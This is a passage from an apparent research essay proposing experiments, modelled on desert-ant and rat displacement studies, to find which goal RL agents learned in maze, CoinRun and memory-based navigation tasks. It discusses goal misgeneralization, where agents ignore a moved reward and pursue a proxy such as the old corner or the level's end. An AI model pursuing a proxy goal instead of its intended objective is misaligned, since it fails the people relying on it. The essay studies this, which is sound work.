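If one of the two accounts is correct, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, the direction account is now about 5,300 times as likely as the other.

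That assumption is doubtful here, because neither account fits the result well. The direction account predicts about 18 runs to the end, and if it were correct, a result of 14 or fewer would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The ratio is so large because the corner account fits much worse.

The agent might use different strategies in different mazes. The result is about 22 times as likely if the agent goes to the end 70 percent of the time as it is under the direction account, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because the 70 percent comes from the result itself. The experimenter should look for something the six exceptions have in common, such as a small maze, and then test whether it predicts the agent's behavior in new mazes. A mixed result would not be surprising, since the agent that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

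The error rates also matter, and an experimenter could measure them by training one set of agents to stop at the old corner and another to go to the end of the passage, then counting how often each set makes a mistake. The 20 mazes should also differ, because running the agent 20 times in the same maze would mostly show how consistently it behaves there.

### A changed goal or an unfamiliar image?

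The agent has never seen a passage outside the square outline of a maze. If it stops at the old corner, it may have been heading there, or its network may have failed to process the new part of the image. The same problem affects the tests with off-center mazes and closed-off corners.

When Mini's team added random numbers about as large as those in the cheese edit to the network's activity, the agent's behavior became somewhat incoherent. When they subtracted the actual cheese difference, the agent could usually still navigate to the top right. It therefore probably did not ignore the cheese simply because the edit had disrupted the network.

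An experimenter could run a similar control for the passage, drawing it in the same place but leaving a wall across its entrance. All three accounts predict that the agent will go to the old corner. If it wanders instead, the unfamiliar image is probably the cause.

For an agent that follows cheese, the experimenter could also put cheese at the end of the open passage. If the agent can't reach it, its stopping at the corner in the original probe is weak evidence for a place strategy. This check doesn't work for an agent that ignores cheese, but the experimenter can still measure how directly it travels. An agent that takes 32 steps to reach a square 30 steps away, and reaches the same square from several starts, is probably not moving at random.

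Even a direct path doesn't prove that the agent has a different goal. The network might misread the altered image and send the agent efficiently to the wrong square, much as a displaced ant runs to its fictive nest. For example, if the network uses the padding to estimate the corner's position, moving the maze could make that estimate wrong. The experimenter could move the maze by different amounts and see whether the agent's endpoint moves with the maze, stays in the same part of the image or falls somewhere between.

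The experimenter could also make passages familiar during training by adding dead-end passages to the left and bottom walls of the training mazes, while keeping the cheese in the top-right corner. The agent would learn to handle passages, but the corner and direction accounts would still predict the same behavior in every training maze. A passage at the top-right corner would then be new only in its position. This requires training a new agent, so the result might not apply to the original one.

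## The CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level

The maze agent sees its whole maze at every step. In CoinRun, the other game in which Langosco and colleagues moved the reward, the agent sees only the part of the level around it. This difference changes what researchers can learn from applying several of the animal designs.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game seen from the side, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with deadly obstacles such as chasms, saws and pacing enemies in between. Only the coin gives a reward. An episode ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A near-perfect agent needs 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level. A program generates the levels and varies the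 number and length of their sections.

### When the coin moved

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the Langosco paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on ordinary levels with the same set-up as for the maze. They then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, sometimes running into the coin on the way. The researchers graph how often each outcome occurred but don't give percentages.

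*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a replication in which the experimenters made the coin invisible as a control. The agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same as with a visible coin. If the coin had attracted the agent even weakly, the agent should have earned more when the coin was visible, so it probably collected coins only by accident.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin was in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. The more often the coin was moved in training, the less often the agent later missed it and ran to the end. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the same experiments, noted that 2 percent was enough to cut these failures to about a third, but that agents died or got stuck more often after such training. An agent that dies or gets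 stuck halfway can't run past the coin to the end, so this may explain part of the drop.

Another remedy in the replication was to put the coin at a random place in the last 20 percent of each training level. The agent then learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The maze agents needed more variety in training than this.

### A wall the agent can walk through

jbkjr and Langosco describe what the agent learned as "move right" in one passage and as reaching the far right end of the level in another. In an ordinary level the two lead to the same spot. So does a third possibility, that the agent approaches the wall at the end as a beacon.

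In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tested the wall's effect by letting the character pass through it. Their agent has two parts, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic helps train the actor but does not choose its moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the character reached the wall.

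The actor went through the wall and continued right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. If the runs were independent, this result would be unlikely with a true stopping rate above about 2.6 percent. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to move right rather than to move to the wall.

Walking into the wall is not strong evidence by itself, because in an ordinary level a policy that had learned to stay beside the wall could do so by holding down the right button and letting the wall stop the character. The agent's failure to turn back once it was through is stronger evidence. But in training the end wall was never on the character's left, so the agent had no chance to learn to approach it from that side. The result is therefore strong evidence against a general attraction to the wall, but weaker evidence against a habit of running toward a wall on the right.

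### The view follows the character

Cobbe and colleagues report that each observation in the original game is a 64-by-64-pixel image centered on the character. Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version, whose documentation, PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark*, lists a centered view as the default and a full-level view as an option. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), which evaluates agents on two other Procgen platform games, notes that rewards and obstacles may lie outside the agent's view.

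Like the maze agent, the CoinRun agent has no memory. Its network assigns each action a probability, π(a | o), that depends only on the current image o, so identical images produce identical probabilities. Suppose the view extends 10 blocks to the right, and two levels are identical except that one ends at block 60 and the other at block 120. Until the character is within 10 blocks of the nearer end, the two levels look the same, so the agent must behave the same way in both, apart from chance. The end of the level therefore can't guide the agent until it appears on the screen.

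Without memory, the agent also can't track how far it has run. The original game painted the character's speed into a corner of the image, but *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, explains that the current version does not. A single image therefore doesn't directly show even the agent's speed.

If the scenery changes along the level, the background could reveal the character's position to the agent. Procgen has an option for plain black backgrounds, so an experimenter could check whether the agent behaves the same without the scenery.

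### What a place goal can still mean

An agent without memory can reach a place it can't see if each view along the way shows where to go next. A person can follow signs to a railway station, for example, without remembering the last sign. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent didn't need such cues because the end was always to the right.

The agent could also switch strategies partway, running right until the end of the level appears and then heading for a particular spot there, much as displaced ants switched from the home vector to landmarks near the vector's end. In that case, the agent would be navigating to a place only on the last screen.

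"Finishing the level" is ambiguous too, since it could mean reaching the last part of the course or making the episode end. In training, the agent did both when it touched the coin. In *coinrun videos*, an agent trained with the coin only at the end of the level goes to the end without getting the coin, and the episode eventually times out.

The CoinRun agent may have such a goal even though it doesn't search as a displaced ant does. If nothing on the screen changes, the agent can't tell whether it has been at the end for one step or 500, so it can't decide that it has waited long enough. In the tests below, finishing the level therefore means reaching the last part of the course, whichever direction leads there.

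### Four proposed tests

Under the *rightward rule*, the agent moves right and jumps over whatever is in the way, but does not plan a route that leads left. This rule merges the response and direction strategies, as in the maze. Under the *end-wall account*, the agent approaches the end wall when it is visible and otherwise moves right, as it did in training.

All four tests are proposals, and none includes the coin. According to PyPI, the code for a single game is often under 300 lines and experimenters can modify it, so building such levels should be practical.

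| Proposed test | Rightward rule | End-wall account | Finishing the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short mirrored level, start at the right | stays at the right | runs left to the end wall | runs left to the end |
| Longer level | runs to the new end | runs to the new end | runs to the new end |
| End wall mid-level that the character can pass | runs on to the real end | stays at the wall or returns to it | runs on to the real end |
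| Dead end that it can leave only by moving left | gets stuck | gets stuck | moves left and finds the way on |

#### Mirroring instead of rotating

Experimenters could rotate a T-maze, but rotating a CoinRun level by 180 degrees would turn the floor into the ceiling, and gravity would pull the character away from the path. Rotating it by 90 degrees would turn the path into a vertical shaft. Mirroring the level left to right keeps the floor at the bottom and moves the start to the right side.

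The experimenter should mirror the level's layout but keep the controls the same. Flipping the rendered image instead would make the right button appear to move the character left. An unfamiliar view can also stop an agent from playing competently. In a 3D game described in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent got stuck near the top of the map when the experimenters flipped its observations vertically.

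In a full-length mirrored level, an agent might see from the first screen that the course leads left, but once the start is out of view, nothing may show which way it came from. A policy that had learned to finish levels could then turn around and run back to the start. The mirrored level should therefore fit on one screen, with the end wall visible on the left. The wall behind the start must look different from the end wall, or the end-wall account would also predict that the agent stays at the right.

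If the agent runs left, it is not following the rightward rule, but it could be trying either to reach the end wall or to finish the level. If it stays at the right, only the rightward rule predicted this among the three explanations, but the agent may be unable to run and jump to the left.

*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests a way to check this. It provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if it needs little extra training to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. The experimenter could train a copy of the agent on mirrored levels with the coin at the left end, and train a new agent on the same levels. If the copy learned much faster, the original agent probably had most of the necessary skills. But the copy may learn a new goal during this training, so its later behavior would not show what the original was doing.

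#### Lengthening the level

A longer level tests whether the agent has learned to run a certain distance, as the displaced ants did. All three accounts predict that it will run to the new end, so that result would not distinguish between them. The training levels already varied in length, and an agent without memory can't measure distance, so the agent is unlikely to stop where a shorter level would have ended.

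The test is still useful as a control for the other designs because it shows whether an unusually long course causes trouble. The experimenter should record deaths separately from stops, because an agent can reach the end of a longer course less often without heading for somewhere closer. If it has a 97 percent chance of surviving each section, it will get through five sections about 86 percent of the time but 20 sections only about 54 percent of the time. The new level should also be short enough to finish within 1,000 steps.

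#### Moving the end wall

An experimenter could test whether the end wall is a beacon by placing a copy of it halfway along a level, letting the character pass through it, and putting familiar ground on the other side. Koch and colleagues tested a permeable wall only at the end of the level.

If the agent continues to the real end, it could be following the rightward rule or trying to finish the level. If it stays at the wall, the end-wall account is the best explanation, but an agent trying to finish the level might also stop there if it mistook the wall for the end of the level. Making the ground beyond the wall clearly visible would make that mistake less likely.

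She could also start the character just to the right of the wall, with open ground ahead. To reach the wall, the agent would have to turn left, so holding down the right button would no longer keep it there. Under the other two accounts, it would run right.

To check that the test can detect an attraction to the wall, she could train a comparison agent to reach the end wall from either side. If even that agent walked through the permeable wall and kept going, the test would be poor.

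#### Forcing a retreat

A detour is a better test in CoinRun than in the maze, because the maze agent had practiced moving away from the corner, while CoinRun rewards progress to the right. But agents sometimes had to retrace their steps in CoinRun-Platforms, Cobbe and colleagues' harder game with coins scattered over the level. The researchers gave those agents memory, which they considered necessary for exploring well.

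The obvious design, a dead-end corridor that the character enters from the left and has to leave the same way, would be unfair to an agent without memory. If the agent walks right at some point on its way in, it will favor walking right again when it returns to that point and sees the same image, so it can leave only by chance. It might fail the test even if it normally headed for the end of the level by any visible route.

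The route should therefore never pass through the same point twice. For example, the character could run right along an upper floor to block 20 and drop onto a middle floor, where a wall too high to jump over blocks the way right. To the left, at block 12, a hole leads down to a lower floor, which extends rightward to the end of the level. The hole and the lower floor should be visible from where the character lands, but the end wall should not.

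An agent following the rightward rule would get stuck at the wall on the middle floor. So would one following the end-wall account, since it moves right whenever the end wall is out of sight. Under the three accounts as defined here, only an agent trying to finish the level would walk left, drop through the hole and continue to the end. But an agent with a more sophisticated rightward rule, such as "find a route to the farthest visible point on the right", would do the same. To tell these two apart, the experimenter could build a level whose last stretch leads left, with both the end of the level and a dead end farther to the right in view. An agent trying to finish would go left, while one seeking the farthest point on the right would enter the dead end.

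If the agent gets stuck, the result is consistent with both the rightward rule and the end-wall account, and the agent may also have failed because the level looked strange. Langosco and colleagues give the example that changing the image contrast can make a CoinRun agent incompetent. A useful control is a level with the same three floors and drops, but with the hole on the middle floor to the right of where the character lands. An agent that gets through this version but gets stuck in the other probably has trouble moving left, rather than with holes or unfamiliar scenery.

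## Agents with memory and the displacement test

Moving the maze agent or the CoinRun agent somewhere else halfway through a run, as researchers do with desert ants, would reveal no more than starting it there, because both agents have feedforward policies. A displaced ant heads the wrong way because it still relies on a sum of the steps it took before the move. These agents keep no such sum, so the move can't cause the same error.

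A small exception is an agent that sees motion in the image itself, as in the original CoinRun game, or receives the last few frames together. It might briefly act on a speed that no longer applies. The error should disappear almost at once, because each speed reading covers only one step, unlike a home vector, which adds up the movements of a whole trip.

### How to displace a recurrent agent

A recurrent policy has a memory state, h, which it updates at each step from the previous state and the new observation o:

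hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent then chooses its action from hₜ. If o includes the agent's speed and heading, training can turn part of h into a running estimate of position. Whether this happens depends on the task. A memory would probably change little for the maze agent, because every image already shows the whole maze.

A displacement test therefore needs a task that requires memory. In the proposed task, an agent starts at home, at (0, 0) in a large field, collects a token, and earns its reward by returning home and stopping there. It senses its own speed and heading. The field and its landmarks are the same on every trip, but the agent can see a landmark only when it is within a few meters of it. On most training trips the token is at (12, 0), 12 m east of home, and on the others it is somewhere else.

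For the probe, the experimenter puts the token at (12, 9), so the home vector is (−12, −9), which is 15 m long. After the agent collects the token, she moves the agent 20 m north in a single step, to (12, 29). She sets the speed reading for that step to zero and leaves the agent's heading and h unchanged. Then she records where the agent stops. She uses an unusual token position because, after an ordinary trip, an agent following a stored vector and one repeating its usual movement would both go 12 m west.

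| What guides the agent | Memory kept | Memory reset | Memory from a trip to (5, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector stored on this trip | (0, 20) | no directed run | (7, 17) |
| Recognized place | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Fixed movement, 12 m west | (0, 29) | (0, 29) | (0, 29) |

For the reset, the experimenter replaces h with the agent's state at the start of an episode, at the moment of the move. This corresponds to putting an ant into its nest, where its running sum returns to zero. If the agent runs to (0, 20) with its memory intact but not after a reset, the run depended on something in its memory.

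Resetting the agent's memory erases more than a visit to the nest does. The ants kept a copy of the vector to the food, whereas the agent loses everything, possibly including the information that it is on its way home. It may then wander just because it has never carried a token with an empty memory. The fixed movement also survives a reset only if the agent can still observe whatever triggers it, such as the token.

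The test in the last column avoids most of these problems. The experimenter replaces the agent's memory with its memory from another trip, saved just after it collected a token at (5, 12). This memory is normal for an agent about to go home, but its home vector is (−5, −12). If the agent now runs to (7, 17), its memory determined both the direction and length of the run.

The move also has to be much larger than the agent's ordinary error. In *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026) modeled a four-wheeled robot on desert ants. When it returned by path integration from walks averaging 51.8 m, it began searching 2.1 m from its nest on average, and once 8 m away. A displacement of 2 m would have been indistinguishable from that error. The experimenter should therefore first measure how widely undisturbed agents scatter around home.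 She should also lift some agents and put them back in the same spot, to check whether the interruption itself confuses them.

An experimenter can save an agent just before the displacement and start every version of the probe from the same copy, so nothing the agent learns in one probe can affect the next. In this respect, testing agents is easier than testing rats or ants.

### Shortcuts and borrowed memories

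Early work on agents with memory looked for vector-based navigation and shortcuts. In 2018 Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do path integration. Some of its units came to resemble *grid cells*, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), these grid-like units helped reinforcement-learning agents navigate difficult environments and take shortcuts as mammals do. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) reports that the network learned vector-based navigation in a square arena 2.2 m wide.

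Banino's group trained the network directly on path integration, so its running estimate of position isn't surprising. The shortcuts don't show whether the agent followed a vector to the goal or used a map of the arena, and the same ambiguity remained for the four blind rats in the sunburst maze. Displacing the agent could help distinguish the two, because an agent relying only on the vector would miss the goal by the distance and direction of the move.

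In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked what an agent stores in memory when it is trained only to reach a goal. Their agents moved through virtual copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. They could step forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Each agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to its starting point. In houses they had never entered, the agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal on 95.1 percent of trips.

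The agents mostly followed walls, so their paths were often longer than necessary. Wijmans and colleagues scored each successful trip by dividing the shortest possible distance by the distance traveled, and scored failures as zero. The average was 62.9 percent. When the researchers limited the agents' memory to the current step, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

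The researchers then copied the agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which they had trained separately to begin trips with such memories. The second agent made the same trip from the original start and scored 85.0 percent.

The difference between 62.9 and 85.0 percent somewhat overstates what the memory contributed, because Wijmans and colleagues counted the first agent's failed trips as zeros but did not test the second agent on them. Two control groups give a fairer comparison. One started with an empty memory, and the other with the memory of an untrained network that the experimenters had moved along the first agent's path. Agents with the trained memory scored 13 points higher than either group.

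Much of the improvement came from leaving out unnecessary loops. The first agent made at least one such loop on 62 percent of 216 sampled trips, and the average loop was about 8 m long. The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never visited. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second was on average 32 cm from the nearest point of the first agent's path, or 55 cm when it traveled in the opposite direction. These are modest shortcuts for an agent 20 cm wide, but replaying the first agent's steps in order would not have produced them. The memory was also just as useful for the return trip, which is hard to explain if it contained only a sequence of movements.

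This experiment transferred knowledge of the house, but not a home vector that the network had computed itself, because the position sensor summed the agent's movements and gave it the total at every step. The ordinary displacement test would therefore be misleading here. If an experimenter moved the agent while holding the sensor reading fixed, the agent would head for the wrong place because its input was wrong. In an empty room, even a feedforward policy could make that error by subtracting the position reading from the goal's coordinates and walking that distance and direction.

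A variant without the sensor would be a better subject for the displacement test. Wijmans and colleagues trained second agents that had only the first agents' memory and a record of their own last action. These agents often completed trips of up to 5 m, so they must have tracked their progress to some extent. An experimenter could move one of them mid-trip and see whether it missed the goal by the distance it was moved.

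The more recent *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) comes closer to the last column of the table. Its agents had a written summary of past experience as their memory and had to fetch a key and open a door. The experimenters replaced each agent's summary once with one from another run, leaving its network and everything else unchanged. On their next attempt, agents went first to where the key had been in the other run far more often than with their own summary or an empty one. For the rest of the task, they also opened fewer doors than agents with an erased summary.

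The comparison with the empty summary matters because an agent that had only lost its memory would have no reason to choose that location. But the result doesn't show whether the summary represents the location as a place on a map, a vector from the agent's position at the time, or a set of moves. To find out, the experimenters would have to move the agent as well as change its memory.

### Moving the agent or moving its estimate

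In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) did move their agent and keep its memory, though for a different purpose. The agent had to find a goal in a 10 by 10 maze while seeing only the 3 by 3 squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, the program returned it to the start with its memory intact. Its paths became shorter over successive attempts. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96 percent of the time, and by the last attempt its paths were close to the shortest possible.

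If this agent keeps a running estimate of its position, the estimate should be wrong each time the agent is moved back to the start, unless something corrects it. But the agent had been moved this way in thousands of training mazes, so it could have learned to recognize the start, or that reaching the goal means it is about to be back there. Desert ants corrected their course only slightly in open-jaw training, but they had far fewer trips to learn from. To be informative, a displacement would therefore have to happen partway along the route, where the agent had never experienced one.

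Misiek and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the robot had no usable home vector. They placed it 12 m from its nest and let it search by vision alone for at least 90 seconds. The center of its search was 13.9 m from the nest before it had made any learning walks, and 1.8 m away after five or more. Three white cylinders had stood around the nest. When the researchers moved them 4 m to the northwest in tests of two experienced agents, the search shifted in the same direction. When they removed the cylinders, the robot still searched near the nest, apparently guided by trees and buildings.

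These results show what place recognition looks like on its own. The designers built the robot's path integration and visual homing themselves, so the results don't reveal an unexpected strategy. Because both systems are known, the robot would be a good way to check the displacement test. An experimenter could move it with its home vector intact and see whether the test correctly identified both.

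An experimenter can also change an agent's estimate of its position without moving the agent. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents on a straight track 200 units long. At each step an agent could stop or go, and it earned a reward by stopping between 95 and 105. A signal marked this zone on half the trials, and on the others the agent had to work out its position from its speed. It still stopped in the right zone when the experimenters halved or doubled its usual speed, so it was not just counting time steps.

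Hawes and Nolan found two combinations of unit activity that closely followed the agent's position. While the agent moved, they held these combinations at their usual values for one point on the track. The agent never stopped if that point was far from the reward, but it stopped all along the track if the point was at or just before the reward zone. Even on trials with the signal, the agent responded to it only when the held values matched a point near the zone. Similarly, the ants released at the nest entrance with a full home vector mostly ran past it.

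Holding the estimate still is a more drastic change than displacement, which makes the estimate wrong but lets it keep changing. An ordinary displacement test would be easy to add. Suppose an experimenter moves the agent from 40 to 70 without changing the speed signal. On trials without the zone signal, an agent that relies on its running estimate should stop at about 130, 30 units too late. On trials with the signal, it would enter the reward zone when its estimate was about 70. If it stopped there, the signal would have overridden the incorrect estimate.

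*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes foraging agents that could be tested in two dimensions. Their arenas measured 96 by 96 squares, but the agents saw only a 9-by-11 window. They learned to return directly to food patches they had found earlier, and did much worse when the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a feedforward one. The researchers also trained some agents to estimate their position relative to the start. Leaving out this training hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones.

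This output would be useful in a displacement test because it shows the agent's estimate directly. An experimenter could move the agent 20 squares and watch both the output and the path. If the output remained 20 squares off while the agent walked straight to the real patch, the agent would not be navigating by the position it reports. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) decodes a simulated drone's position from its memory quite accurately, but this alone doesn't show that the position guides the drone, because an agent's memory can contain information that its policy makes little use of.

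### Why the shape of a path is not enough

When an experiment has no displacement, researchers often try to identify strategies from the paths. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) describes this approach with recurrent agents in a simplified version of the water task. The simulated pool was a square box 300 units wide, with an invisible platform 20 units wide near one corner. The agents saw the colors and distances of the walls in front of them and started each episode at a random point, facing a random direction.

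Liu and Borisyuk sorted the paths into five types:

- stuck, barely moving from the start
- circling the box on a regular track
- testing a corner, then correcting course
- reaching the platform indirectly, after a few detours
- going directly to the platform

They labeled 100 to 200 examples of each type by hand and trained an image classifier on them. It agreed with their labels about 80 percent of the time, and more than 90 percent when it only had to separate the last three types, which they call spatial, from the first two. In a box with one small poster on the north wall, agents mostly circled early in training and later tested corners or went directly to the platform, a change broadly like that in rodents.

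But a path can look direct even when the agent doesn't know where the platform is. In one version of the box, two corners looked the same, so the best an agent could do was try the nearer one and then the other. The first corner was correct half the time. The classifier labeled those runs "direct" and the rest "corner test", although the agent followed the same strategy in both. In a box with four identical walls, the classifier labeled about a quarter of the runs "direct" because the first corner happened to be the right one.

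A lucky guess and a run to a known location can produce the same path, so a more accurate classifier couldn't tell them apart. An agent following a stored vector or approaching a poster near the platform would also run straight. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to change something that makes their endpoints differ. For example, she could move the platform to the other matching corner and check whether the agent still makes the same first choice.

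### What each result would mean

If the agent in the proposed field test runs to (0, 20) and stops, and the control runs go as predicted, it was relying on a vector from that trip. This doesn't mean its goal has changed to (0, 20). If it passed no landmarks on the way, it had no evidence of the error. The experimenter should repeat the test with the landmarks around home in view at the release point. An agent that still follows its vector is ignoring information that would have taken it home.

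An agent's behavior after it stops is harder to interpret than an ant's. An ant that fails to find its nest keeps searching, which is a reason to think the nest is its goal. An agent with perfect speed readings in training would always have arrived exactly at home and never needed to search. If it stops at (0, 20) and stays there, it may just never have learned what to do when home isn't there. Adding errors to the speed readings during training would make searching useful, so the agent could learn to do it.

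If the agent goes to (0, 0), it has recognized something in the field. It might have used landmarks for the whole trip, or it might have used one landmark to correct its estimate of its position and then followed a new vector. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter could hide all the landmarks after the agent has seen the first one. An agent that still reaches (0, 0) must have corrected its estimate.

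A stop at (0, 29) would suggest a habit of going 12 m west, which was the right way home on most training trips. An agent with that habit could have earned most of the reward without learning where home was.

The agent might also start along its stored vector and correct itself later. Suppose it runs 10 m toward (0, 20), sees a familiar landmark at about (4, 23) and turns toward (0, 0). Neither the vector nor the habitual movement explains this path. The agent would have reached the same place by two different means, which is better evidence that home is its goal than a successful run using only one of them. But the agent could also produce this path with two separate rules, following the vector until a landmark appears and then doing whatever it has learned to do there.

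Knaden and Wehner briefly showed ants a familiar set of cylinders, and a similar experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenter would remove the landmark just after the agent turns. If seeing the landmark had corrected the agent's estimate, the agent should continue to (0, 0). If the landmark controlled the agent only while it was visible, the agent should turn back toward (0, 20), as the ants went back to the end of their home vector.

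Or the agent might stop between the two predicted points. If d is the displacement and the agent gives its stored vector a weight w between 0 and 1, the endpoint is

home + w × d

A stop at (0, 10) after a move of 20 m north gives w = 0.5. A single result could be an ordinary error, so the experimenter should repeat the test with moves of 5, 10, 20 and 40 m. If w is constant, the agent should stop at a distance from home proportional to the length of the move. If w is close to 1 for small moves and close to 0 for large ones, the agent relies on its memory only when that memory roughly agrees with what the agent sees.

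If the agent wanders after the 20 m move, the test has failed to identify a strategy. The runs in which the experimenter lifted the agent and put it back in the same spot may show why. If it wanders in those runs too, the interruption disrupted it, and its behavior after the move is little evidence of where it was heading.
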